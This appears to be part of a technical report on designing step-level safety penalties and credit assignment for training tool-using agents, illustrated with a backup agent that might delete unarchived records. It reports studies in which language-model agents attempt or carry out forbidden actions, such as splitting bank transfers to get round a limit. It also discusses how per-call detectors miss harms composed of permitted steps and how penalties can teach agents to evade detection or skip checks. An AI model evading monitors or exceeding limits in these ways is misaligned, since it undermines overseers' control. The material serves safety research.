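*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveyed this line of work and compared four ways of recording a replaced action for training. The table applies them to a blocker that archives a folder when the backup agent tries to delete it.

| Method | What the trainer records |
|---|---|
| Naive | The delete command, with the reward that archiving earned |
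| Penalty | The delete command, with that reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | The archive command, with its reward, as if the agent had chosen it |
| Both | The penalized delete command and the archive command |

The main test was a simulated drone that had to hold its position against random disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues trained it with five reinforcement learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. The safeguard substituted either a random safe action or the safe action closest to the agent's choice. With both kinds of substitution, the penalty method gave the highest reward and the smallest share of steps on which the safeguard had to change the action. It also outperformed the average of the agents trained with no safeguard. Recording the safe action, alone or with the penalty, helped only when the substitute was the closest safe action, and hurt when it was a random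 one.

This is better evidence than the grid world because it averages 50 training runs for each method, and it suggests the opposite effect on performance. The falling intervention rate also shows that the penalized agents learned to propose safe actions more often, but it doesn't measure how well they would have flown without the safeguard.

The two methods that record the safe action have a further problem for language models, because they train the agent on an action it didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this fits poorly with on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current model's own behavior. GRPO is one of these. To use either method, the backup agent's trainer would have to insert an archive command into the trajectory and update the model as if it had written the command, which amounts to adding a demonstration. Li and Shi add scripted demonstrations openly, early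 in training, which seems cleaner than adding one every time the blocker acts.

### What happens when the shield comes off

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant test here. Agents learned to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake loses if it runs into the other snake or itself. A shield calculates each move's risk of a collision within the next several steps and blocks moves that are too risky. The strict version blocked moves with more than a 1% risk, and the permissive version blocked those with more than a 50% risk. In some runs, agents also received a reward of −100 for each blocked move. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

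| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked move | 741 | 925 |

The four agents perform almost the same with the shield on. With it off, the agent that was not penalized for blocked moves wins 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. A developer who tested only with the shield on would have missed this gap. Penalizing blocked moves recovered 78 of those 172 games with the strict shield and 43 with the permissive one.

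The penalty helped, but the agent that actually crashed and lost 100 points for it learned the most. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was harder to learn from than one for the collision itself because it fell on moves that could lead to a collision some steps later. They also penalized every available move that the shield blocked, including moves the agent would never have picked. A trainer can avoid both complications by penalizing the backup agent only for delete commands that it wrote and that would have destroyed records immediately. The table doesn't show the spread across training runs, so the order of the two penalized agents could easily change if the training were repeated.

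The backup agent should be allowed to carry out the deletion during training, because the sandbox is disposable and an executed deletion gives the detector a definite loss to penalize. The tools in Shen's environments likewise carry out forbidden actions. Calls that could have effects outside the sandbox, such as an upload to an outside server, still need to be blocked, and for these the attempt itself has to be penalized. Some training episodes should also include refused calls, because the agent will encounter them in production and needs to respond sensibly. Whatever the mix of blocked and executed calls, the trained agent should be tested with the blocker off.

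### Attempts by language-model agents

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempted and executed violations separately. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger transfers to avoid the limit. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received ordinary requests that conflicted with the limit. Some requests were plain, while others were ambiguous, needed arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. Each request ran without tools, with tools and a blocker, and with tools but no blocker, for a total of 1,500 runs. The experiment involved no training.

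Without tools, Llama never advised breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. On requests that needed arithmetic, it attempted violations 82% of the time with the blocker and carried them out 41% of the time without it.

Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as unsafe intentions that the environment suppressed, but the 41% comes from the runs without a blocker, where nothing was suppressing them. The gap may instead reflect only the fact that half the runs had a blocker. Each kind of request had 50 runs with the blocker and 50 without, and the paper's combined rate of attempted and executed violations for this kind is also 82%. If Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, the combined rate would be 82 out of 100, and executed violations would make up 41 of the same 100. The paper doesn't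 give the counts, so this is a guess, but it fits the set-up because the model always picked its most likely next token and should therefore have opened both runs in the same way.

The 82% figure holds under either reading and is the more useful number. In the runs with the blocker, no forbidden transfer went through, so a check of the final account balances would have found nothing wrong, even though the agent tried to break the limit in about four runs out of five.

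The paper's example of a single request also shows that a blocker and a rule can cover different things. With the blocker on, the model, which the paper doesn't name, asked for one $2,000 transfer and was refused. With it off, the model made two $1,000 transfers, which breaks the rule against splitting even though each transfer is within the limit.

### When a refused call is a mistake

An agent can run into a blocker for reasons that have little to do with bad intentions. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that checks each proposed tool call against a formal policy before it runs. They tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The system stopped 1,702 calls. The largest groups, which overlap, were:

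- 572 calls that lacked authority, mostly because the customer hadn't confirmed the change or didn't own the order or account
- 551 invalid calls, nearly all of them telecom agents trying to use tools that belonged to the customer's device
- 411 calls made too early, such as changing a record before looking it up
- 313 calls that the policy prohibited outright

If a trainer subtracted λ for each blocked call, an agent that used the wrong tool would lose as much reward as one that tried to change a stranger's order. Some blocks weren't the agent's fault. Of the 1,702 calls, 72 failed because of bugs in the software that connects the checker to the environment. Another 164 broke only two rules that were stricter than the policy the benchmark gives the agent.

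On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only access to data, although many harmless tasks required writing it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Penalizing the blocked writes would teach the agent to avoid actions that its tasks require.

To separate mistakes from violations, it helps to ask whether the agent could have known the rule, from its instructions or an earlier refusal, and whether it tried again after being refused. The backup agent's instructions forbid deleting unarchived records, so its first attempt should count as a violation. Leaving even one attempt unpenalized is risky when the rule is stated, because one attempt is enough to destroy the records on a machine without a blocker. If the file system refuses access to a shared folder that the instructions never mention, the first attempt is a reasonable way to find out.

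A second attempt is easier to judge if the agent was told why the first was blocked. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different refused actions | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions the agent later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |
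| Task success | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents repeated themselves less and recovered more often, although the difference in task success could be chance. Even with an explanation, they properly completed only 9.1% of the actions they were first refused. These are small models, and some of their repeated calls probably came from confusion rather than persistence. A penalty on repeats would discourage both, which seems acceptable because a confused agent that keeps trying to delete records is also dangerous.

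Agents should also have a legitimate way to request access. If the backup agent uses a request tool and the operator says no, the agent has behaved correctly and should not be penalized. If it tries to grant itself administrator rights, it has broken a rule even if the system rejects the change. Without a request tool, it is harder to tell whether an agent is checking for permission or breaking a rule, because it can only learn whether an action is allowed by trying it.

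Penalizing attempts can also teach an agent to evade detection instead of avoiding harm, and this risk is greatest when the detector relies on the agent's own reasoning.

### Leaving the decision to a judge model

A trainer who uses a language model as the detector may unknowingly leave this decision to the model. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a test for such detectors from records of agents at work. People labeled each record safe or unsafe and flagged the borderline ones. Luo and colleagues then made two versions of the 1,476 safety records, one with the borderline cases relabeled by a strict standard and the other by a lenient standard.

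As judges, GPT-4.1 agreed more with the lenient labels (90.0%, against 78.2% of the strict ones), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more with the strict labels (83.5%, against 74.1% of the lenient ones). A blocked deletion is a borderline case because the intention was harmful but the outcome was not, so two trainers who gave the same instructions to different judges could penalize different things. Labeling runs only as safe or unsafe makes this worse, because a blocked deletion must be grouped with either the clean runs or the runs that destroyed records.

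Luo and colleagues address this by showing the judge similar past cases, each with its correct label and a written explanation. This raised GPT-4.1 to 86.5% on the strict version and 93.8% on the lenient one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92.0% and 86.0%, respectively. The backup agent's trainer could do the same with labeled examples of refused, mistyped and reversed deletions. The trainer doesn't need a judge when a fixed rule can recognize the attempt, as it can for most delete commands.

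### What to penalize

Penalizing attempts also affects the choice between step-level and trajectory-level penalties. A detector that checks only the final state can't find a refused deletion, because the disk looks the same as if the agent had never tried, so the trainer has to read the log. If the agent is refused at call 7 and then archives the records properly, a trajectory-level penalty also counts against the recovery, while a step-level penalty on call 7 doesn't.

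The table assumes the backup agent's rules and a λ large enough to deter an executed deletion.

| What happened | Penalty | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion ran | λ | The records are gone |
| The system refused it, and the instructions stated the rule | λ, on the refused call | The same command would destroy records on a machine without the blocker |
| The system refused it under a rule the agent couldn't have known | None the first time, λ for a repeat | The refusal must explain the rule |
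| The agent asked for access and the operator said no | None | Asking is the compliant action |
| A typing error stopped it | Usually none | A corrected retry incurs λ |
| A simulated tool reported success | λ | A real tool would have to accept the command |
| The agent deleted the records and later restored them | λ minus a small refund | The remainder must exceed the gain from deleting |
| The agent considered deleting and didn't | None | There was no attempt |
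| The blocker's own software failed | None | The agent did nothing wrong |

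## Tracing a late harm to the step that caused it

A step-level penalty applies to a specific step, but harm doesn't always show at the step that caused it. Suppose the backup agent deletes a folder of unarchived records at call 3, and no rule checks the call as it runs. The agent finishes the backup and runs a restore test at call 18. The test fails because the records no longer exist anywhere, and that failure is the first sign that something went wrong.

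A trainer could penalize call 18, but the restore test destroyed nothing, so the penalty would discourage the agent from discovering the damage. If the agent deletes records in 30% of its episodes and receives a penalty of λ only when a restore test fails, running the test lowers its expected reward by 0.3λ. Training then makes the test rarer, which also weakens the penalty for deleting, because only the agent's own tests now detect the damage. With λ = 1, the earlier condition $\lambda d > 0.35$ fails once the agent tests in fewer than 35% of the episodes where it deletes records, and training would then favor deleting records without testing for the damage.

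The trainer can prevent this by running a separate restore test after every episode, so that the agent gains nothing by skipping its own. A failed test shows that harm occurred, but the trainer still has to trace the harm to call 3.

### Start with the log

Tracing a late harm to the step that caused it often requires no learning. If the sandbox logs which call removed each file, the trainer can look up the missing records in that log. If the sandbox saves a copy of the disk and the archive after each call, the trainer can use binary search to find the first copy with a record missing. This works because a lost record stays lost, and it takes at most five comparisons for 18 copies.

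Comparing saved copies of the environment shows during which call the records disappeared, but an earlier call may be to blame. Suppose the agent shortens the retention period of a cleanup job at call 3, and the job deletes the records at call 11, while the agent is reading a log file. The comparison identifies call 11, although the change at call 3 caused the deletion. Cases like this need a method for assigning credit over time.

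### How discounting weakens the blame

Many reinforcement learning methods discount future rewards and penalties, multiplying them by a number γ, usually a little below 1, for each step of delay. This reduces the noise that distant events add to a step's score. A penalty of λ at call 18 counts as $\lambda\gamma^{15}$ at call 3.

| Discount γ | Share left after 15 steps | Share left after 60 steps | λ needed to deter the deletion at call 3 |
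|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | above 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.55 | above 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.05 | above 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.002 | above 1.70 |

The last column assumes that deleting still adds 0.35 to the expected task reward and that the trainer doesn't discount that reward, as in ordinary GRPO. If the trainer discounts both the task reward and the penalty, the problem nearly disappears, because the task reward arrives even later, at call 20. At γ = 0.95 the threshold would then be 0.32. The problem arises when the trainer combines an undiscounted task reward with a discounted penalty, which could easily happen if separate software computes them.

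Discounting also gives later calls more blame than the deletion that caused the harm. At γ = 0.95, the restore test gets the full penalty, a harmless call 17 gets 0.95 of it, and the deletion gets 0.46. Because the agent's episodes have a fixed maximum length, the trainer can set γ to 1, but then calls 1 to 18 all get equal blame.

### Crediting the whole trajectory

The trajectory-level penalty, which also ignores how far each call is from the harm, takes the least work to apply. It relies on the blame for harmless calls canceling out over many episodes. The blame for the restore test, a harmless call, averages out if the agent runs the test in every episode. But if the agent tests mainly when it suspects a problem, the test appears more often in harmful episodes and gets lasting blame, even though the penalty depends on the trainer's own check rather than the agent's test.

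Long episodes make the method noisier. Zhang cites the RAGEN experiment, in which agents trained on a sparse episode reward settled into repeating the same safe actions, but treats this as one study's finding, not a general rule about episode length.

### Learning a cost for each step from episode labels

Researchers in robot control and simulated driving have worked on a similar problem. They often have a label for a whole run, such as "unsafe", and want a cost for each step. The methods below learn that cost from many labeled runs, then train the agent to keep it low.

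Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, present a method named RLSF. An evaluator, human or software, watches a run, divides it into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. Every step inherits its segment's label, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the state and the action. With enough data, the classifier's estimate that a step is safe approaches

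$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. The method gives a step a cost of 1 if this falls below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each backup episode is a single segment, and 60% of the episodes cause harm. A disk listing that opens every episode then appears in safe segments only 40% of the time, so the method wrongly flags it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that this kind of error occurs whenever a safe step is more common in unsafe segments than in safe ones. They expect shorter segments and more data to reduce it, but only single-step segments are certain to remove it. The learned cost never falls below the true cost, so an agent that keeps its learned cost within the limit also keeps its true cost within it. The trainer has to know that limit in advance.

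The method also has a problem with late harm. If the recorded state shows that the folder is missing, calls 4 to 18 take place in states that occur only in harmful episodes, so the classifier would flag all of those calls, including the restore test.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) bases each step's cost on how much the step lowers the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. Its model reads a run from the start and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability, and a step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor. If an agent destroys records, the harmless steps that follow get factors near 1 and costs near 0. The model learns from labels on whole runs or on opening portions of runs, without knowing the true costs or their limit. It assumes that later steps can't undo a violation, which fits destroyed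 records.

The failed restore test can still get most of the blame. Suppose the estimated probability of a clean run falls from 0.95 to 0.20 at the deletion, stays there, and falls to 0.01 when the test fails. The penalty is $\ln(0.95/0.20)$, or about 1.6, for the deletion and $\ln(0.20/0.01)$, or about 3.0, for the test. The test gets the larger penalty, even though the estimated probability of a problem was already 80%, because the logarithm depends on the ratio between the probabilities rather than their difference.

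Labeling the opening portions of a trajectory would help. If the trainer checks the saved disk after call 5 and labels the trajectory up to that point "violated", the model has to place the drop at or before call 5, which leaves little of it for call 18.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks. On all eight tasks in their main results, its average cost stayed below the limit of 25. A simpler method that also had to infer the costs and the limit exceeded it on five, and RLSF, which was given the limit, exceeded it on one. The learned cost typically peaked near the moment when the accumulated true cost crossed the limit. In these simulations a step incurs its true cost immediately, so the result shows that the method can find when a limit was passed, but not that it can find a cause 15 steps before any visible damage.

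*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RCI, for spreading a late safety signal back over earlier steps. In its setting, a safety monitor halts a run at the first unsafe moment, so each harmful run has one label, at its end. RCI trains a sequence model to predict a run's total cost from the steps so far. Each step's cost is the rise in that prediction when the step is added. The last step also gets any remainder, so that the costs add up to the original total.

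For example, the prediction for the backup agent might rise to 0.1 at call 1, to 0.3 when the agent measures the largest folder at call 2, and to 0.9 when it deletes the folder. If the prediction then reaches 1 at call 18, the four costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Measuring the folder gets a positive cost because deletions often follow it. But if the agent then archives the folder instead, the prediction falls back towards 0 and the archiving step gets a negative cost, which offsets the earlier ones. TraCeS can't offset earlier costs this way, because its factors never exceed 1.

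Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the cost in this way leaves the best policy unchanged, however bad the sequence model is. This doesn't show that the method traces a harm to the step that caused it, because the result also holds for a model that always predicts 0, which leaves all the cost on the last step. The proof also relies on undiscounted totals being equal, while the paper's training target includes a discount.

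In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, violations fell roughly fivefold. The loss of task reward was not statistically significant, but there were too few training runs to rule out a moderate loss. In the experiment most relevant to late harm, shifting the stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction raised violation rates less for RCI than for the comparison methods. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the model finds statistical associations and identifies risky situations, not necessarily the actions that caused the harm.

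### Credit for the segments of a tool call

For language-model agents, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, use a similar idea in a method named CARL. They split a run where the agent's context changes. One segment writes a tool call, a second reads the tool's reply and condenses it into a short note, and a final segment writes the answer. A run with $K$ tool calls therefore has $2K + 1$ segments. A critic, built as a small addition to the model itself, estimates the probability of a correct final answer at each boundary. The advantage of a segment is the change in that estimate:

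$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

For the last segment, the actual reward replaces $V(s_{k+1})$. There is no discounting, so a mistake at the start of a run keeps its full weight.

Scoring a tool call separately from the agent's reading of its result helps trace a harm to the step that caused it. Suppose the backup agent lists the archive at call 2, misreads the listing as showing that the folder is there, and deletes the folder at call 3. A rule that penalizes deletions would penalize only call 3. Now suppose a critic trained to predict harm estimates the chance of finishing without harm at 0.8 both before and after the listing is returned, 0.3 after the agent writes its mistaken note, and 0.05 after the deletion. If each step is blamed for the drop in this estimate, the listing gets no blame, the note gets 0.5 and the deletion gets 0.25.

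CARL's critic predicts whether answers will be correct rather than whether harm will occur. On three question-answering benchmarks that require search, CARL raised the share of exactly correct answers by 6.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with the best reinforcement learning baseline. When the critic was not first trained on the model's own earlier runs, accuracy on one of the benchmarks was about 9 points lower.

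All methods based on changes in a prediction share a weakness: they blame the step where evidence of the harm reaches the predictor, even if an earlier step caused it. If the agent's text gives no hint that the folder had not been archived, the estimate stays high until call 18 and then collapses, so the restore test gets the blame again. A predictor with more information than the agent would fix this. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, a method whose critic reads information available only during training, such as the correct answer and the rest of the run. The backup agent's critic could read the true contents of the disk and the archive, so its estimate would fall at call 3.

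### Judging steps in hindsight

Once an episode is over, the trainer can also estimate how closely each action fits the outcome. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does this with the agent's own model. It adds the successful outcome to the model's input and computes the probability of each action the agent took. It then divides each probability by the average for the run and keeps the result within fixed limits, which gives the action's weight. The weight multiplied by the discounted reward is the action's hindsight score. HCAPO normalizes these scores across the group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

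As it stands, the method can't identify the step that caused a harm. A failed run has a reward of 0, so every action in it gets a hindsight score of 0, regardless of its weight. In successful runs, Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight signals to zero, so if the backup agent finishes the job by deleting records, the method can't single out the deletion as the harmful step.

A trainer could adapt the method by giving harmful runs a reward of −λ and adding a description of the harm to the model's input, though Tan and colleagues didn't test this. If the description said that the restore test failed, the model would assign a high probability to the agent having run that test, and the test would get extra blame for discovering the harm. The description should instead say that records are missing.

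On ALFWorld, the household tasks described earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the figures were 73.8% and 66.1%. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from earlier papers and did not rerun GRPO themselves. The hindsight calculation took only about 8% of training time, because the model scores existing text and doesn't generate any.

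The agents' WebShop runs also shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, because the method withholds credit from steps that contribute little to success. This is desirable for shopping tasks, but checking an archive copy or running a restore test also contributes little to finishing a backup. A trainer who used this method without a safety signal might teach the agent to skip those checks.

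### Comparing different choices from the same state

Prediction and hindsight both rely on a model's judgment. A more direct method is to find several episodes that reach the same state and compare what the agent did next in each and how the episode ended. GiGPO, which Zhang describes and Tan and colleagues use as a baseline, does this by grouping steps that share a state and comparing them with one another, in addition to comparing whole episodes as GRPO does. SALT, the averaging method described earlier, pools steps that take the same action, while GiGPO compares different actions.

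Suppose four backup episodes reach the same state after call 2. Two agents archive the folder, and one of them finishes the backup. The other two delete it, and again one finishes. With λ = 1, the total rewards are 1 and 0 for archiving, and 0 and −1 for deleting, so the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. GiGPO attributes this difference to call 3 because the episodes diverged there. The 15-step delay has no effect because the comparison uses total rewards. At call 18, GiGPO would compare the agents whose records are gone only with each other, and they receive the same penalty whether or not they test.

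Tan and colleagues list GiGPO's results for the same 7-billion-parameter model as 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, so HCAPO's advantage over it is well within the variation between runs. Both benchmarks have small, repetitive worlds where episodes often revisit the same state. Two backup agents that write their own shell commands may never share a state after the first call or two, and then GiGPO has nothing to compare.

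In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) create the match deliberately. They define a safety-critical step as a point where the agent can continue the task either safely or unsafely, and where its choice determines whether the run turns out safe. Call 3 fits this definition because the agent can finish the backup whether it archives the folder or deletes it. Call 18 doesn't, because the records are gone whatever the agent does, and this is a principled reason not to penalize the restore test. The definition leaves out situations where the only safe choice is to abandon the task, such as when the archive is full.

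Their method builds a training example from each unsafe run:

1. Fixed conditions supplied by the benchmark detect a violation, either in a proposed action or in the final state, such as a tap left running.
2. GPT-4o reads the run and the broken condition, picks the responsible step and writes a short correction.
3. The simulator returns to the state just before that step.
4. The agent chooses again with the correction in its input.
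5. The trainer removes the correction and keeps both actions as a pair, one safe and one unsafe, from the same starting point.

A second model discards pairs in which the new action doesn't fix the problem, can't be carried out, or depends on facts that only the correction supplied. Training then makes the safe action more likely and the unsafe one less likely. This is preference training, not a penalty in the reward. A trainer could also use the same pairs to decide where to apply a step-level penalty.

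The agent was a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and it directed a simulated household robot. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe actions from the same state raised the number of test tasks it completed safely from 1 to 9 out of 32, but lowered the number it completed at all from 21 to 19. Training on whole safe and unsafe runs, with no shared starting point, produced no safe completions. This supports step-level comparison, but a copy trained only to imitate safe actions completed 7 tasks safely. On a larger set of 147 tasks with an added distracting object, paired training and imitation were nearly equal, at 35.5% and 34.7%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the agent a safe action, and less from contrasting it with the unsafe one. Lee and colleagues also used the 32 tasks to choose which version of the model to report, so those scores are probably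 somewhat inflated.

Delayed harms remained a problem. Of the 10 test runs that finished the task unsafely, 9 left a hazard in place at the end. The method also depends on GPT-4o's choice of step, and Lee and colleagues say that choice can be wrong, especially for hazards with a long chain of causes.

### Rerunning from a snapshot

The most compute-intensive method tests by experiment whether a suspect call caused the harm. The trainer restores the sandbox to its state just before that call and runs the agent to the end several times with the original call and several times with a different one, then compares how often harm follows.

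This resolves the cleanup-job example, where using the saved disk copies gave the wrong answer. From the state before call 3, leaving the retention period alone saves the records and shortening it loses them. From the state before call 11, the records are lost whichever file the agent reads. They are also lost whether or not it runs the restore test at call 18. All the blame therefore goes to call 3.

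Zhang describes when comparing a call with a substitute gives an unbiased estimate of the call's effect. The two branches must start from the same full state, including anything hidden from the agent, and continue with the same agent, stopping rules and scoring. The estimate is always relative to the substitute, so deleting a folder looks harmful compared with archiving it but harmless compared with deleting it using a different command.

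Zhang also proves that a text log alone may not even be enough to tell whether a call helped or hurt. Suppose a second system happens to hold a copy of the records exactly when the agent deletes them, because both depend on something nobody logged. No deletion in the log causes a loss, so the log fits both a world where deleting is always harmless and one where it would be disastrous on any other occasion. More text from the same source can't settle which is true, but restoring the state and trying the other action can.

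Restoring an earlier step exactly is hard. Putting the earlier text back into the model does not restore the sandbox or the model's exact internal state, and outside services and clocks will have changed. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to see how much their results vary. Resetting a sandbox can also take seconds to minutes.

The number of reruns is a bigger problem. Testing a substitute for every call in one 20-call episode, with eight reruns each, would take 1,680 calls, 84 times as many as the original episode, and the original choices need reruns too. Zhang reports that AgentPRM, a method that replaced such reruns with a learned critic, was eight times more sample-efficient. A sensible compromise is to identify a suspect call with a method that needs less compute, as SafeBranch does with GPT-4o, and use reruns to confirm it. Testing call 3 alone, eight times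 with each choice, takes 288 calls. That is practical for a sample of harmful episodes, and the sample would also show how often the first method identifies the wrong call.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Method | Setting of the tests | What it was trained to improve |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Simulated driving and robot control | Safety costs |
| TraCeS | Simulated robot control | Safety costs |
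| RCI | Simulated highway driving and a robot arm | Safety costs |
| SafeBranch | Vision-language model directing a simulated household robot | Safety of task completion |
| CARL | Language model with search and Python | Correct answers |
| HCAPO | Language-model agents in household, shopping and search tasks | Task success |
| GiGPO | Language-model agents in household, shopping and search tasks | Task success |

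None of these experiments traced a safety violation by a language-model agent that uses software tools. The closest is SafeBranch, whose agent chooses among household actions rather than writing commands. A per-step cost is much easier to learn in the driving and robot experiments than it would be from shell sessions, because the state is usually a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and similar states recur constantly.

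Zhang notes that researchers have tested credit methods for language models on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software-engineering agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. The backup agent's 20 calls fall within the tested range, but an agent that works for a whole day would exceed it, and a harm could surface hundreds of calls after its cause.

### When two steps are both needed

Suppose the trainer penalizes only permanent loss of records. The agent deletes the records at call 3, but the file system keeps a recoverable copy until the agent purges old copies at call 11. Changing either call prevents the harm, so an experiment that changes one call and reruns the episode assigns the full penalty to each. Suppose instead that the agent schedules the records' folder for deletion at call 3 and deletes it directly at call 11. Changing only one of these calls still leaves the records lost, so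 the same experiment assigns no penalty to either.

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives a consistent way to divide the penalty. Each cause gets its average contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In both examples, each call gets half the penalty. The trainer has to test every combination of suspect calls, which means 4 combinations for two calls but more than a million for 20. Zhang describes a method, SCAR, that samples combinations instead.

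Half the penalty may be too little, though. If purging the old copies raises the expected task reward by 0.35 and λ is 0.6, a share of 0.3 doesn't deter it. By the time the agent reaches call 11, the loss depends entirely on what it does next, so charging the full λ there gives the right incentive even though the two charges add up to more than the harm. Dividing blame fairly and deterring each choice are different goals, and training needs the second. (Harms in which no single step is guilty call for a different treatment, which the next section describes.)

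### When the harm comes after the episode

If the agent sets the cleanup job to delete the logs after 30 days, all the records are still intact at call 20. Every method above starts from a label or a score, and for this episode either one would show no harm.

The trainer can sometimes make the harm appear before scoring by advancing the sandbox's clock 30 days and letting scheduled jobs run. Where that is impossible, the trainer can use a step-level rule to penalize shortening the retention period on unarchived records, without waiting for the damage. The remaining option is to accept a late label. That fits poorly with GRPO, which learns from the current model's own episodes, because the model will have changed by the time the label arrives. RCI learns from a fixed store of old runs, so a late label could still be useful there if those runs resemble what the agent does now.

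### When the step was reasonable

If the archive tool wrongly reports that a folder is safely stored, and the agent checks that report and deletes the folder, a rerun would correctly show that the deletion caused the loss. But a careful agent would have done the same. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from sensible attempts to gather information and from cases where the agent lacked information it had no way to get. According to Zhang, most current methods don't make this distinction.

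A trainer can start by asking whether the agent could have detected the error. If it could have opened the archived copy and compared it with the original, as the compliant agent does, then the agent's fault was skipping that check, and a penalty on the deletion is defensible. If nothing available to the agent would have revealed the error, the trainer should remove the penalty from that episode and repair the tool.

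An occasional unfair penalty does limited damage if the tool fails about as often in training as in real use. If the tool is wrong once in 100 reports and λ = 1, the average penalty for trusting it is 0.01, which is about right for the risk. But trainers who build tests for late harm tend to fill them with broken tools, because those produce the failures they want to study. If the tool is wrong half the time in training, the average penalty for trusting it is 0.5. The agent would then learn to ignore correct reports too, and might stop deleting even logs that are safely archived.

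## Harm that arises only from a sequence of permitted calls

A composed harm is harm from a sequence of calls that would each be permitted on its own. Suppose the backup agent also has to tell an outside contractor which backups failed. At call 5 it reads the customer table to see whose records are affected. At call 9 it writes a summary, with names and account numbers, to a reports folder. At call 14 it makes the folder public because the contractor has no company account. The rules permit each call. The agent needs the table for its work, writes a report every night, and often publishes the same folder when the reports contain only disk statistics. Together, the three calls disclose customer data.

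People can also deliberately cause harm through a sequence of permitted calls. Several research groups have found that agents often carry out a harmful request when it is split into harmless-looking ones.

### No penalty weight is large enough

A detector that reads one call at a time computes $v_t = f(a_t)$, where $a_t$ is call $t$. The function $f$ gives 0 for the read, the write and the publishing call, so the step-level penalty is

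$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = \lambda \cdot 0 = 0$$

whether λ is 1 or 1,000. A multiplier that rises until violations stop doesn't help either, because the measured cost is already zero. A trajectory-level penalty that relies on the same detector is also zero. Meanwhile the contractor gets the report and the episode earns its task reward, so training makes all three calls more likely.

There is some direct evidence that real detectors miss this kind of harm. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers AgentSpec, a tool that checks each call against handwritten rules. AgentSpec does not flag attacks made of permitted steps, because each call can satisfy the rules.

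If the trainer forbade publishing altogether, the agent would learn to stop publishing status reports too. Suppose the agent publishes a folder in 80 of 200 episodes, and only 10 of those folders hold customer data (illustrative figures). The rule would penalize 70 harmless calls to catch 10 harmful ones.

What the detector lacks is information about calls 5 and 9. If it takes the whole history up to the current call as input,

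$$v_t = g(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the tool's reply to call $t$, then $g$ can give 1 at call 14. The step-level penalty then works without any change. The agent can learn from this penalty because its own input also contains calls 5 and 9, so it can learn to publish disk statistics but not customer summaries. If a run is so long that the early calls have dropped out of the agent's input, the agent pays for something it has no way to know.

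The detector can check the environment's state, as Li and Shi's rules do, instead of reading the raw history. This works only if the state records both what each folder contains and who can open it. The methods below differ mainly in what they keep about the past.

### Running totals

At minimum, the trainer can keep a running total across calls. Suppose the agent may copy up to 500 customer rows per job and copies 200 in each of three calls. A limit of 500 rows per call would allow all three. The running total reaches 600 at the third call, so the detector flags that call and any later one that adds rows. The cumulative allowances in Shen's tasks work this way, and a similar total would catch the two $1,000 transfers in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank.

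Totals are hard to dispute because computing them requires no judgment about meaning. But they only cover harms that can be measured by quantity, and even one summary of 30 customers is a disclosure. A total also has to cover the right period. If it resets with each episode, an agent that copies 450 rows in every nightly job never exceeds the limit.

### Labels that follow the data

The trainer can instead label the customer table as confidential and have the sandbox copy that label to any file the agent writes after reading the table, and to the folder that contains the file. Publishing a labeled folder is then a violation. Security researchers call this technique information-flow control.

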